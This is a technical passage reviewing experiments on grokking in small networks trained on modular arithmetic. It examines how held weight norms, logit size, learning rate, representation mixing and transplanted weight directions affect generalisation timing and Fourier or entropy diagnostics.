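From $\rho = 0.85$ to 1.15, the medians fit

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{\alpha\rho}, \qquad \alpha \approx 7.4,$$

so each extra 10% of norm roughly doubles the grokking time. A finer sweep of ten norms gave $\alpha = 7.64$ and a good fit up to $\rho = 1.25$.

The fit fails above that. Extending the line from the three lower norms predicts about 39,000 steps at $\rho = 1.30$, compared with 27,925 in the table. The team repeated $\rho = 1.30$ with 12 seeds and a budget of 160,000 steps, so that every run could finish, and the median was still 0.71 times the prediction. At $p = 41$, the ratio was 0.39. The paper gives the upper limit of the exponential range as 1.25 in some places and 1.15 in others.

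There is also a lower limit on the held norm. At $p = 31$, networks held at $\rho = 0.85$ fitted their training data but did not grok within the budget, and their test accuracy rose only slowly. The paper suggests that the held norm was too small for the solution to form efficiently. This is an exception to its claim that a network groks at whatever norm it is held at, and the team left $p = 31$ out of its fit across task sizes. For the other four primes, the exponents were 7.92, 7.56, 7.42 and 7.07. One shared exponent of 7.49 fits nearly as well as four separate ones, though this comparison is based on only twelve medians.

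It isn't clear that the curve is an exponential. A power law with exponent 7.1 fits all four medians in the first column of the table slightly better than an exponential does ($R^2 = 0.995$, against 0.992). The two are nearly indistinguishable over such a narrow range of norms but diverge quickly outside it. At $\rho = 2$, the exponential fitted to the lower three norms predicts a grokking time about 1,500 times as long as at $\rho = 1$, while the power law predicts one about 130 times as long. The measurements support a steep rise in grokking time with the norm but do little to determine the form of that rise.

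Because the rise is so steep, a short training run can make a delay look like a failure. At $\eta = 0.001$, no seed at $\rho = 1.30$ grokked in the first 20,000 steps. The team had previously stopped training there and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. The paper now reports this result for $\rho = 1.30$ without specifying a learning rate, but two of the medians in its table are below 20,000 steps. The high test losses that Liu and colleagues measured at large held norms may also reflect a delay. Some of their transformers were clamped at four times the standard starting norm or more, and some of those might have generalised with much longer training.

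### Why a single rescaling washes out

Rescaling the weights once and then letting their norm change freely had little effect on grokking time. The median varied by a factor of only 1.2 across $\rho$ from 0.70 to 1.30, whereas holding the norm fixed changed it by a factor of 7.3 between $\rho = 0.90$ and 1.15. Shrinking only the embedding, the hidden layer or the output matrix by 20% changed the time by about 3%.

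This is probably because the norm recovers quickly. In the rough model used earlier for weight decay sweeps, where decay and gradient steps balance, any excess in the squared norm shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 500 steps at $\eta\lambda = 0.001$. A norm that starts 30% too high would be less than 5% too high after 1,000 steps, and these networks take about 4,000 steps to grok.

Likewise, when the team shrank the initial weights and let the norm change during training, the norm returned to about $W_c$ and grokking occurred at the usual time. Liu and colleagues nearly removed the delay in a transformer by starting it at a low norm and holding it there. The team's result suggests that most of that reduction came from holding the norm low.

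### A clamp is also a kind of weight decay

Clamping the norm of the whole network cancels AdamW's decay but introduces its own shrinkage, so unused parts of the spectrum still fade. Suppose a gradient step alone would increase the norm by 0.1%. To keep the norm constant, decay and rescaling together must shrink all the weights by 0.1%, which is what AdamW's decay does at $\eta\lambda = 0.001$. A frequency that gets no gradient updates would then halve in about 690 steps, with or without the clamp.

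This makes the clamp hard to separate from a change in $\lambda$. The team trained free networks at $\lambda$ = 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 and plotted their grokking times against their norms at grokking. The networks held below $W_c$ fell on the same curve, so their faster grokking could simply be the effect of stronger decay, as the team accepts.

The paper makes a stronger claim about the slow runs above $W_c$, that no value of $\lambda$ brings a free network to norms of 63 to 71. But its comparison doesn't include any $\lambda$ below 1, and elsewhere it reports that a free network with $\lambda = 0.3$ grokked at a norm of about 63, the same norm held at $\rho = 1.15$. If the norm keeps rising at the same rate as $\lambda$ falls, $\lambda = 0.1$ would give a norm of about 71.

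The grokking times may also agree. If grokking time scales as $1/\lambda$, a free network at $\lambda = 0.3$ would need about 13,600 steps, and the clamped network took 13,426. The ratio that Truong and colleagues measured between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.3$ gives about 9,500 steps instead, so the close match could be luck. It is still quite possible that high clamps can't be distinguished from weaker decay either.

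The team did make this comparison on sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few bits of the input. It reduced the weight decay there, and the clamped networks lay on the free curve both above and below $W_c$. The team suggests that the two tasks differ because parity has solutions at many norms. A simpler possibility is that the sweep on modular addition didn't include weight decay weak enough to show the same result. A few free runs at $\lambda$ = 0.3 and 0.1 would show which explanation is right.

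### Step size and output size

A high norm also makes each update count for less. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that this, and not the norm itself, controls grokking. They work with the effective learning rate, which measures the step size relative to the size of the weights. If multiplying the weights by $c$ leaves a function $f$ unchanged, its gradient at $c\,w$ is $1/c$ times its gradient at $w$. To get the same change in the function, gradient descent then needs a learning rate $c^2$ times as large. Adam roughly cancels the size of the gradient, so it needs one only $c$ times as large. This gives effective learning rates of

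$$\frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}\ \text{for gradient descent}, \qquad \frac{\eta}{\|w\|}\ \text{for Adam}.$$

Lyle and colleagues tested the idea by training a small transformer without normalisation layers on addition modulo 117, using 20% of the pairs and up to a million steps. They let the norm change freely in one set of runs and periodically rescaled the weights to their starting norm in the other. The rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently across seeds, whereas the free networks did so only with strong weight decay. They conclude that grokking depends on the effective learning rate and not on the norm alone.

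The clamp study replies that the norm had about a 19-fold effect in its own runs, compared with about twofold for the learning rate, though its table gives 1.65- to 3.2-fold for the learning rate, depending on the held norm. A direct comparison is better evidence against the effective learning rate being the whole explanation, because the network with the higher effective rate should then have grokked faster. At a held norm of 46.4 and $\eta = 0.001$, the effective learning rate is $2.2\times10^{-5}$ and the median grokking time is 1,492 steps. At a norm of 71.0 and $\eta = 0.008$, the effective rate is five times as high, but the median is 16,893 steps.

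The rest of the effect probably comes from the size of the outputs. In a ReLU network with three weight matrices and no biases, holding the norm at $\rho$ times its usual value gives the same predictions, step by step, as doing two other things:

- holding the norm at its usual value and dividing the learning rate by $\rho$;
- multiplying the outputs by $\rho^3$.

This is only approximate for the clamp study's network, which has biases and a smoothed version of ReLU. Raising $\rho$ from 0.85 to 1.30 multiplies the outputs by about 3.6 and lowers the effective learning rate by a third. Judging by the table, raising $\eta$ enough to undo that drop would still leave a grokking time of about 25,000 steps. So with the effective learning rate held equal, grokking time would still increase about 17-fold, compared with 19-fold otherwise, and the larger outputs are the obvious candidate for the cause.

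Larger outputs could slow grokking in several ways. They make training lazier, and they bring the network closer to the point where rounding error sets the training loss to exactly zero. A repeat of the experiment could separate the size of the weights from the size of the outputs by dividing the logits by $\rho^3$ while holding the norm at $\rho W_c$. It should also log the share of training examples with zero loss. (Singh and colleagues saw larger outputs speed up grokking in a transformer with an unclamped norm, but there the weights could shrink to compensate.)

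Lyle and colleagues' result is compatible with this. They held each network only at its starting norm, so they couldn't see how the grokking time depends on the norm. The starting norm is also fairly low. When Liu and colleagues let the norm vary freely on a similar task, it rose well above its starting value during memorisation and dropped below it only when the network generalised. Holding the norm at its starting value would have kept the network out of the slow, high-norm stage.

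They also give the clearest evidence that the effective learning rate matters at a fixed norm. They trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking, and then raised it. The networks grokked when the rate was raised to 0.01 but not when it was raised to 0.001. The norm was controlled throughout, so a change in step size alone can start grokking. Anyone who clamps the norm should therefore keep $\eta$ fixed across the held norms and repeat part of the experiment with $\eta$ proportional to the norm.

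### Which norm to hold

Holding the total norm fixed makes sense only if it sets the size of the outputs. LayerNorm, a common normalisation layer, largely cancels changes in the size of the weights before it. In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, the clamp study found that the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training fractions. The norm of the unembedding, the final matrix that turns activations into logits, varied by only 3–5%. The unembedding comes after the last LayerNorm, so its norm still sets the size of the logits.

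A stable norm does not necessarily control when grokking occurs. No single clamp controlled the timing in this network. Holding the unembedding above its usual norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two, and holding an earlier group of weights had a comparable effect.

When the team removed LayerNorm, the total norm had a strong effect again. The median grokking time was 718 steps at $\rho = 0.85$, 6,608 at 1.00, 73,966 at 1.15 and 99,920 at 1.20. The exponent over the first three is 15.45, about twice as large as before. The paper doesn't derive either exponent. The exponent may be larger here because the longest path through this transformer multiplies six weight matrices, compared with three in the simpler network, so the same change in norm changes the outputs more.

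Lyle and colleagues show that a clamp can also block grokking for reasons that have little to do with the circuit. When they added normalisation layers to their transformer and kept rescaling its weights, the model did not generalise at all. They explain that normalisation made the inputs to the attention layer much larger than usual, so each head concentrated on very few inputs and became hard to train. The clamp prevented the network from spreading its attention over more inputs by shrinking the query and key matrices. Applying weight decay to the normalisation layers' trainable scale factors restored grokking.

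For a Fourier diagnostic of the embedding, this suggests the following choices:

| Network | What to hold | What to log as well |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation layers | Total norm | Norm of each layer, size of the logits |
| Normalisation layers | Unembedding and embedding, in separate runs | Scale factors of the normalisation layers, spread of the attention |

Logging each layer's norm matters even without normalisation, because clamping the total norm still lets the norm of individual layers change. In the clamp study, each layer's share of the total shifted by up to about 0.06 during training, as much as in unclamped runs. Lyle and colleagues' general method instead returns every layer to its own starting norm. That works better for a diagnostic that uses only one layer, but it also places a tighter restriction on what the network can learn.

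### Generalising while the norm rises

Instead of holding the norm still, an experimenter can push it up. Golechha did this in the MNIST experiment by rewarding large weights:

$$\mathcal L' = \mathcal L - \delta \sum_i w_i^2, \qquad \delta = 2\times10^{-10}.$$

The network still generalised late, while its norm climbed from about 100 to several hundred. Golechha concludes that weight norms don't cause grokking.

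Adam can amplify even a reward this small, because it scales up tiny gradients. The reward contributes $-2\delta w$ to the gradient of each weight. Once the gradients of the ordinary loss are far smaller than Adam's constant $\varepsilon$, which is $10^{-8}$ by default in PyTorch, dividing by $\varepsilon$ turns the reward into an outward push of $0.04\,\eta w$ per step. Golechha's settings include a weight decay of 0.01, which pulls inwards by $0.01\,\eta w$. Together they act like a weight decay of −0.03. If the default $\varepsilon$ was used, this explains how such a small reward could make the norm grow instead of shrink.

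The run is a good counterexample to the claim that the norm has to fall. It doesn't show that the norm has no effect on timing, since in the clamp study high norms delayed grokking without preventing it. The evidence is also thin. Golechha found $\delta$ by a manual search and gives no number of seeds, and the starting weights were eight times the standard scale, a recipe that may produce a delay for reasons of its own. (The clamp study describes this work as grokking without weight decay, which doesn't match Golechha's settings.)

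### A transformer with bounded activations

In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) trains a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs. The model rescales its activation vectors to length 1 before each sublayer and after each residual addition, and it also rescales the columns of the unembedding matrix to length 1. Each logit is then 10 times the cosine of the angle between the final activation vector and an unembedding column, so it always lies between −10 and 10.

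The table gives the mean epoch at which ten seeds grokked. Every seed reached 100% test accuracy.

| Network | $\eta = 0.0001$ | $\eta = 0.0006$ |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, $\lambda = 1$ | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Bounded, $\lambda = 1$ | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Bounded, $\lambda = 0$ | 2,480 | 820 |

In the bounded networks, training and test accuracy rose together, with no separate period of memorisation. One likely reason is that these networks cannot make the training loss negligible by scaling up their outputs. If the right answer had a cosine of 1 and the other 112 had cosines of 0, the loss would still be $\ln(1 + 112\,e^{-10})$, or about 0.005. Bounding only the unembedding of the LayerNorm network did not remove the delay in generalisation.

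The measurement relevant to diagnostics is the share of the hidden neurons' activity that follows a cosine or sine of $a+b$ at a single frequency. This share was as high as 54% in the LayerNorm network and 63% in the bounded network without decay, but no more than about 29% in the bounded network with $\lambda = 1$. Strong Fourier structure therefore doesn't require weight decay, and here decay seems to have weakened it.

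Yildirim explains this through the effective learning rate. Decay keeps shrinking weights whose size no longer affects the output, so each step changes their direction more and training becomes unstable. These percentages are maxima and examples, not averages over the ten seeds, so the exact differences are not very informative. But the bounded networks all reached perfect accuracy with and without decay, and in successful runs, keeping only five frequencies preserved over 99% of that accuracy. A low share of Fourier activity is therefore not a reliable sign that the network has failed to learn the circuit.

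The constraint applies to the activations and the unembedding but leaves the norms of the other weight matrices free, so it is not a norm clamp. Yildirim argues that it removes the gap in weight norm between memorising and generalising solutions, but limiting the activations doesn't guarantee that. The constraint's effect also depends on the task. On permutations of five objects, none of the bounded networks generalised within 100,000 epochs, although eight of the ten LayerNorm networks did.

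### What a diagnostic should do under a clamp

The clamp study measured grokking times, but its evidence about Fourier structure comes from runs where the norm was free to change. In those runs, the Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum rose as the norm fell. The paper states that this match in timing doesn't establish that the falling norm organises the features. The most useful experiment for diagnostics would be to compute the coefficient throughout the clamped runs. This may need no new training, because the team's code saves copies of the embedding during each run.

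Its coefficient is computed from the squared frequency strengths $F_k^2$, whereas Nanda and colleagues used $F_k$, so the values are not comparable. For example, an embedding with five frequencies of strength 1.0 and 51 of strength 0.5 has a coefficient of 0.07 when computed from $F_k$ and 0.19 when computed from $F_k^2$.

At each held norm, plot the diagnostic against the training step and mark the grokking time. Because the grokking times differ so much, the possible explanations separate clearly:

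| Curves at different held norms | What the diagnostic probably follows |
|---|---|
| Flat in each run, at a level that depends on $\rho$ | The norm |
| Rise after the same number of steps at every $\rho$ | Elapsed training, or a process that ends well before generalisation |
| Rise later at higher $\rho$, reaching the same value at grokking | The circuit |
| Rise later at higher $\rho$, reaching different values | The circuit, mixed with the size of the weights or the way the network encodes its features |

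For example, a diagnostic that is halfway through its rise at 60% of the grokking time should reach that point at about step 900 when $\rho = 0.85$ and at about step 8,100 when $\rho = 1.15$. If it reaches that point at step 900 in both runs, it is not measuring what delays grokking in the slower network. The comparison has to use values from before the transition, since almost any quantity that jumps at grokking will match the grokking time in both runs.

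Restricted and excluded accuracy should replace restricted and excluded loss here, because loss depends on the scale of the logits. In a three-layer network without biases, the logits at $\rho = 1.15$ are about 2.5 times as large as those at 0.85, even if the weights point in the same direction.

A clamp also changes how to read the strengths of the frequencies. If the embedding's own norm stays constant, its squared strengths have a constant sum, so when some frequencies weaken, others must strengthen. Suppose the same embedding starts with five key frequencies at 1.0 and the rest at 0.5. Without a clamp, its Gini coefficient could rise to 0.57 because the other frequencies faded to 0.05. With the embedding's norm held at 4.21, the same coefficient requires the key frequencies to grow to 1.86 while the others fall to 0.09. If gradient updates only offset decay on the key frequencies, the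 clamp produces this growth by scaling up the whole embedding as the other frequencies fade, so the growth isn't proof of a stronger circuit. Test accuracy with only the key frequencies kept is a safer measure here because it doesn't depend on whether the growth came from gradient updates or the clamp.

Two groups of clamped runs are especially useful for finding false alarms. At $\rho = 1.30$ and $\eta = 0.001$, every network trains at a constant norm for at least 20,000 steps without generalising, which leaves a long period in which a diagnostic could falsely signal progress. The networks at $p = 31$ and $\rho = 0.85$ have a low norm and fit the training data perfectly but haven't generalised. A diagnostic that gives them a high score is responding to the low norm or to the fit.

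## Changing the learned structure while the norm is matched

The converse of a norm clamp is to disturb the structure a diagnostic is meant to measure while keeping the norm on its usual path. If the network then generalises earlier or later than usual, the norm can't be the reason. The disturbance may still have changed something besides the structure, so a good test also includes a sham control, missing from most published experiments, that disrupts training about as much but leaves the structure alone.

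### Mixing representations

In their paper on spectral entropy, Truong and colleagues tried to stop their own diagnostic from falling. Their $\tilde H$ drops when the activations just before the output layer concentrate in fewer directions. At every training step, they blended the activations $z_i$ of each example with those of the next example in the batch:

$$z_i' = 0.9\,z_i + 0.1\,z_{i+1}.$$

The network then trained on the average of two losses, one computed from $z_i$ and one from $z_i'$, both using the correct answer for example $i$. In a third condition, the team also rescaled the weights so that their norm followed that of the unmixed runs. The task was the same as in their comparison of predictors.

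| Condition | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing, norm matched to the unmixed runs | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

Restoring the norm increased the grokking delay caused by mixing from about 5,000 steps to 8,300. If mixing had caused the delay by changing the norm, restoring the norm should have removed the delay, so the change in norm doesn't explain it.

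The size of the effect is less certain. The first comparison has $p = 0.044$ in a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The norm-matched comparison is much stronger ($p = 5\times10^{-5}$). Its mean leaves out two networks that hadn't grokked by step 50,000, and counting them at 50,000 would raise it to about 24,500. But the paper reports only ten unmixed runs for 30 norm-matched seeds, so at least 20 of the norm-matched networks presumably followed a norm recorded from other seeds, which could cause some of the extra delay. Forcing unmixed networks along the same path would measure this, but the paper reports no such runs.

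The team's other conclusion is that the delay comes from preventing the fall in entropy. That doesn't follow, because mixing barely acts on entropy directly. If the batch is in random order, blending gives the activations a covariance of

$$(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)\,\Sigma = 0.82\,\Sigma,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance before blending. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, and $\tilde H$ ignores such a factor. Any effect on entropy therefore has to come from how the network responds to the altered training signal.

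Blending does change the training signal. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 10 higher than every other answer's in each example. After blending with an example that has a different answer, the lead is 8 over that example's answer and 9 over the rest. The loss on the blended copy is then 0.012, compared with 0.004 on the original. Training therefore keeps updating the network on examples it has already fitted, with interference from a different example each time. That might slow the circuit's formation whatever happens to the entropy. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that changed gradients, AdamW's running averages and the attention layer could all confound the result.

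A sham control could replace the neighbour's activations with the batch average, which would shrink the leads in half of the loss by about the same amount without the interference. Varying the 10% share would also help, since the paper reports only that value.

According to one figure caption, mixing kept the entropy $\tilde H$ from falling below the threshold of 0.609, yet all ten mixed networks grokked. If the caption is right, grokking doesn't require crossing the threshold, which contradicts the paper's main claim. If the entropy did cross the threshold but later than usual, mixing only delayed the fall. The value of $\tilde H$ at grokking in each mixed run would show which is true.

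### Low entropy without generalisation

The perceptron that Truong and colleagues trained at $p = 41$ gave a clear false positive. Its entropy fell to 0.15 while its test accuracy stayed near zero. It fitted its training data within 500 steps, and a transformer on the same task grokked at about step 1,600.

The entropy $\tilde H$ of a layer with $d$ units corresponds to an effective number of directions, $d^{\tilde H}$. In a layer of 128 units, the threshold of 0.609 corresponds to about 19 directions and 0.15 to about two. A clean circuit with one frequency also needs two directions, a cosine and a sine, so it would have nearly the same entropy as this failed network. $\tilde H$ measures how many directions the activations use, but not whether those directions are useful for addition.

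In this perceptron, Truong and colleagues correlated the main directions of the activations with cosines and sines of the answer $a+b$, and no correlation exceeded 0.052. In five transformer runs, a similar score rose from about 0.12 at the start of training to 0.62 at grokking, while entropy fell. The score and entropy had an average correlation of −0.82 before grokking. They conclude that entropy is a way to observe Fourier structure without choosing a basis. That may be true within their transformer, but the perceptron shows that entropy doesn't always track Fourier structure.

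They suggest that the architecture is responsible, because a perceptron lacks attention's bias towards Fourier features. That can't be the whole explanation, because in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a later paper from the same group, perceptrons learned addition modulo 41 in all 12 seeds at each held norm. The perceptrons in the two papers probably differ in design or training data. Finding the difference would give a useful matched pair of networks, one with the circuit and one without.

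Anyone using entropy as an alarm can address this by checking what the directions encode. A low $\tilde H$ should count as progress only if the activations also follow the $a+b$ waves, or if test accuracy holds up when only the key frequencies are kept.

### Sparse subnetworks

An older experiment, in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023), changes the structure by deleting weights. It builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains small subnetworks that train well by themselves. The main network was a perceptron with a 500-dimensional embedding and 48 hidden neurons, which learned addition modulo 67. After it had generalised, Minegishi et al. deleted the smallest 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their initial values, and trained it again.

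The subnetwork's test accuracy rose at almost the same time as its training accuracy. Subnetworks selected before epoch 25,000, when the full network had not yet generalised, never fully generalised.

To rule out the norm, Minegishi and colleagues trained dense networks with the same starting norm as the subnetwork, and these grokked no faster. But the one-time rescalings in the clamp study showed that a match at the start doesn't last, and a subnetwork should settle at a lower norm than a dense network. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the same amount per step, so when decay and gradient steps roughly balance, the squared norm is proportional to the number of weights. A subnetwork with 40% of the weights would settle at about $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 63%, of the dense network's norm. In the clamp study, reducing the norm by only 15% cut the grokking time by more than half.

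Their second control closes much of this gap. They used three established pruning methods to make other subnetworks with the same number of weights, which should settle at a similar norm. These were no faster than dense networks either. Together, the controls support their conclusion that neither a low norm nor sparsity alone explains the speed, so it must depend on which weights remain.

The weights are selected using a network that has already solved the task, so the selection could carry many kinds of information about the solution. Minegishi and colleagues found periodic patterns in the selected weights, as well as changes in graph measures such as average path length. We can't tell from the experiment which of these properties a diagnostic should track.

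### Transplanting a direction

In a more recent experiment, Truong (2026), *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, replaces the whole structure at once. Truong treats all the weights of a network as one long vector, with a length (the norm) and a direction. He takes two networks that haven't yet grokked, gives one the other's direction while keeping its own norm, and continues training. He also does the reverse, where the network keeps its own direction and takes the other's norm.

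The networks were one-layer transformers learning addition or multiplication modulo 59. Each task had ten pairs of networks, with no seed in more than one pair, so the two kinds of swap gave 40 hybrids. Truong compared the Fourier spectrum of each hybrid's final embedding with those of its two parents. In all 40 cases, the hybrid's spectrum was closer to that of the parent that had supplied the direction.

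This experiment does have a sham control, a random direction at the same angle from the original. It produced final spectra that were no closer to one parent than the other. The effect therefore depended on the donor's particular direction, not just the size of the disturbance. Changing the norm alone didn't change which parent the spectrum resembled.

This is encouraging for Fourier diagnostics, because the spectrum followed the structure when the norm didn't change at the moment of the swap. But the result is partly circular, since the swap transplants the donor's embedding and the measure is then computed from that embedding. Truong also swapped the attention, hidden and output weights separately, and each swap moved the final spectrum in the expected direction. But he did this for only three pairs per task, and swapping the attention and hidden weights together had a weaker effect than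 the strongest swap of a single group.

The norm had a smaller effect on timing. Importing the donor's norm moved the grokking delay about 30% of the way towards the donor's delay. This probably understates the effect of a lasting change in norm, because the norm could drift back after the swap.

Truong also moved the direction gradually from one parent to the other. The final spectrum switched abruptly from resembling one parent's to resembling the other's, and the switch came earlier in networks with a high norm. He concludes that the norm governs how easily a donor's circuit can replace the original one. The norm perfectly separated early from late switches in 20 pairs, but the groups were small. The reported probabilities (1 in 45 and 1 in 120) imply that the 10 pairs for one task were split into groups of two and eight, and the 10 for the other into groups of three and seven. The high-norm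 networks were also further from grokking, so their circuits may have been easier to replace because they were less developed.

### Re-initialised attention heads

A transformer's attention heads usually become less alike after it groks. Verma tests a diagnostic that measures this by how much the heads differ in the spread of their attention. In ten pairs of runs at $\lambda = 0.05$, re-initialising attention heads changed how much the heads later differentiated, with an effect size of −1.19 ($p = 0.0045$), but clipping the weight norm by a matched amount did not.

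The effect size of −1.19 agrees with the $p$-value if it is the mean difference within pairs divided by the spread of those differences. An effect size calculated this way is not comparable with one from separate groups, such as those in the mixing experiment.

Verma concludes that head structure matters here and weight magnitude doesn't. This is useful evidence for the diagnostic, because a simple readout of the norm should have changed with the clip. But the experiment measures how much the heads differ after grokking, not the grokking time, so it leaves open whether similar heads help a network to generalise.

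*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* attributes the null result to LayerNorm making the total norm nearly irrelevant to the network's outputs. This explanation is only partly convincing for an attention measure. In Verma's transformer, normalisation comes before each attention layer, so the query and key matrices still set the size of the attention scores. The null result is therefore informative if the clip shrank those matrices, since that could have changed the spread of attention, but much less so if the clip mostly shrank other weights.

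### Fourier features and spherical constraints

Another way to change the structure is to build it in before training. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) examines the components of a fast-grokking design based on Yildirim's transformer with bounded activations. The design has cosines and sines in the starting embedding, hidden vectors projected to length 1, an output matrix with rows of length 1, logits multiplied by 10, and no weight decay. The paper reports 960 runs in 13 groups of experiments, mostly on addition modulo 113 with 30% of the pairs used for training.

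Fourier features alone had very little effect. The table gives the number of runs that passed 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs and the mean epoch at which those runs passed it.

| Network | Successful runs | Mean epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start, $\lambda = 1$ | 2 of 10 | 44,100 |
| Fourier start, no decay | 0 of 10 | – |
| Fourier start, $\lambda = 1$ | 8 of 10 | 28,550 |
| Projection and normalised output, ordinary start, no decay | 10 of 10 | 1,240 |
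| Projection and normalised output, Fourier start, no decay | 10 of 10 | 720 |

With a Fourier start and no decay, the best test accuracy averaged 0.9%, which is chance for 113 answers. An embedding can therefore contain the right waves long before the later layers can use them, so a diagnostic that examines only the embedding could overrate a network by counting structure that contributes nothing to its answers. The choice of frequencies hardly mattered, with five random sets giving means of 760 to 880 epochs.

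Hampton and colleagues then tested the other four changes in every combination, with an ordinary start and ten seeds each, for 160 runs:

| Hidden vectors projected | Output rows normalised | Logits multiplied by | Without decay | With $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10, epoch 44,100 |
| No | No | 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, epoch 21,900 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, epoch 24,680 |
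| No | Yes | 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, epoch 9,420 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, epoch 4,500 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, epoch 2,760 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 9 of 10, epoch 911 | 10 of 10, epoch 660 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 10 of 10, epoch 1,240 | 10 of 10, epoch 820 |

With weight decay, projection cut the mean by a factor of 8 to 37. However, networks also grokked without projection, and projection did not produce grokking when there was no weight decay.

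In the column without decay, networks generalised only when both the hidden vectors and the output rows had length 1. Only these settings rule out the unlimited logit growth that stalled Prieto and colleagues' networks. Hampton and colleagues don't draw this connection, but they warn that projection changes both the geometry and the size of the outputs, and that their design can't separate the two. Their experiment also compares one structure with another without matching the weight norm between settings.

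A further sweep, over the logit multiplier, comes closer to isolating the effect of output size. With projection, normalised output rows and decay all in place, the multiplier alone sets the largest possible logit. Mean grokking times stayed between 580 and 820 epochs for multipliers from 1 to 10, then rose to 2,000 epochs at a multiplier of 20 and 5,480 at 50.

The acceleration did not extend to every task. The full design succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on multiplication modulo 113 and on addition modulo 97, but in only 1 of 10 on subtraction modulo 113 and 0 of 10 on addition modulo 59. These tests had no matched runs of the ordinary network. At $p = 59$, the best test accuracy averaged 30.0%, the same as the share of pairs used for training. A network that treats $a+b$ and $b+a$ alike but otherwise only memorises would score about that, because about 30% of the unseen pairs have their mirror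 image in the training set. The failure at this prime may be due to the smaller training set, which has about 1,040 pairs instead of 3,830. The five starting frequencies are not an obvious cause, because they still give five different waves.

The design's success also depended on depth. It succeeded in all ten runs with one layer, but in only three with three layers and two with four. It succeeded more often with five to seven layers, then failed in every run with 10, 11, 12 and 16 layers, depths at which 9 or 10 of the 10 ordinary networks succeeded. Some networks also succeeded early but didn't stay accurate. In a separate 100-run study with five splits of the data, all 25 two-layer networks of each kind passed 95%, but at epoch 50,000 only 20 with the full design were still above it, compared with 23 ordinary ones.

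For someone choosing a Fourier diagnostic, the most important numbers come from another 20 runs that all lasted 50,000 epochs:

| | Ordinary network, $\lambda = 1$ | Full design, no decay |
|---|---|---|
| Mean test accuracy | 37.5% | 100% |
| Embedding variance explained by the five strongest frequencies | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Effective number of embedding directions | 22.9 | 80.2 |

Both measures of concentration are higher for the mostly failing networks than for the perfect ones. An even spread over 56 frequencies would put 8.9% in any five, so the successful embeddings were not very sparse. The likely reason is that weight decay removed unused parts of the ordinary embeddings but not of the others. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that decay is responsible, but it does show that a Fourier sparsity threshold set using networks with decay can fail badly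 in networks without it.

### Does entropy or the norm govern the delay?

Two papers from the same group seem to disagree about what drives delayed generalisation. The entropy paper concludes that falling entropy, not the norm, is the primary driver. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* concludes that the norm causally controls the delay.

The measurements themselves are compatible. Mixing delays grokking at a matched norm, so something besides the norm affects the delay. Holding the norm higher also delays grokking, so the norm, or something that changes with it, matters too. Both results could belong to one causal chain, in which a high norm slows the formation of features, entropy falls later, and the network generalises later. The comparison of predictors in the entropy paper doesn't help to choose between the norm and entropy as explanations, because a step close to generalisation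 should predict it better than an earlier cause does.

The networks also differ. The norm levels off before grokking in the entropy paper but falls in the clamp study's free runs. It is unclear from the entropy paper's list of settings whether its transformer has normalisation layers. If it does, matching the total norm would not match the outputs.

The exclusive claims don't hold up. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) revises the group's own claim about the norm by separating the size of the weights from the size of the logits. He held perceptrons at 1.15 times their usual norm at grokking and divided the logits by a fixed temperature before computing the loss. This changes the logits without changing the norm.

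| | $p = 59$ | $p = 97$ |
|---|---|---|
| Median grokking time at the usual norm | 3,675 | 1,775 |
| Median grokking time at 1.15 times that norm | 12,600 | 6,050 |
| Share of the added delay removed by restoring the logit size | 83% | 89% |

These medians come from 12 seeds per setting. The temperature barely changed how long the networks took to fit their training data, so it didn't simply speed up all learning. Across a grid of four norms and three temperatures, the size of the logits at grokking explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time, and the held norm explained only another 1–2%. That regression is weaker evidence than the temperature test, because the logits at grokking are an outcome of training.

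Under cross-entropy, most of the norm's effect on the delay comes from larger logits. The remaining 11–17% may arise because each update is smaller relative to the weights when the norm is higher. With squared error, the norm had a smaller effect, and the logits did not explain it.

Truong found that moving weight norm between the embedding and the output layer, with the total fixed, changed the grokking time by a factor of up to 2.2 at $p = 59$ and 1.7 at $p = 97$. In the mixing experiment, the norm-matched networks took 1.6 times as long as the unmixed ones. Matching the total norm still allowed norm to shift between layers, and the blended loss favored such a shift. The shift could therefore be large enough to explain the delay, which also weakens the case for entropy, though nobody has shown that it occurred. Smaller logits alone would not explain the delay, since they made grokking come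 sooner in the temperature test.

A decisive experiment would combine the interventions in one network without normalisation layers. It would cross three held norms with mixing shares of 0, 5 and 10%, fix each layer's share of the norm, and adjust the temperature so that the logits have the same size at the same stage of training. It would record $\tilde H$ throughout. The possible results have different implications:

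| Result | Implication |
|---|---|
| Mixing no longer delays grokking | It had worked through the logits or the balance between layers |
| Mixing still delays grokking, and networks grok at very different entropies | Entropy doesn't have to reach a particular value |
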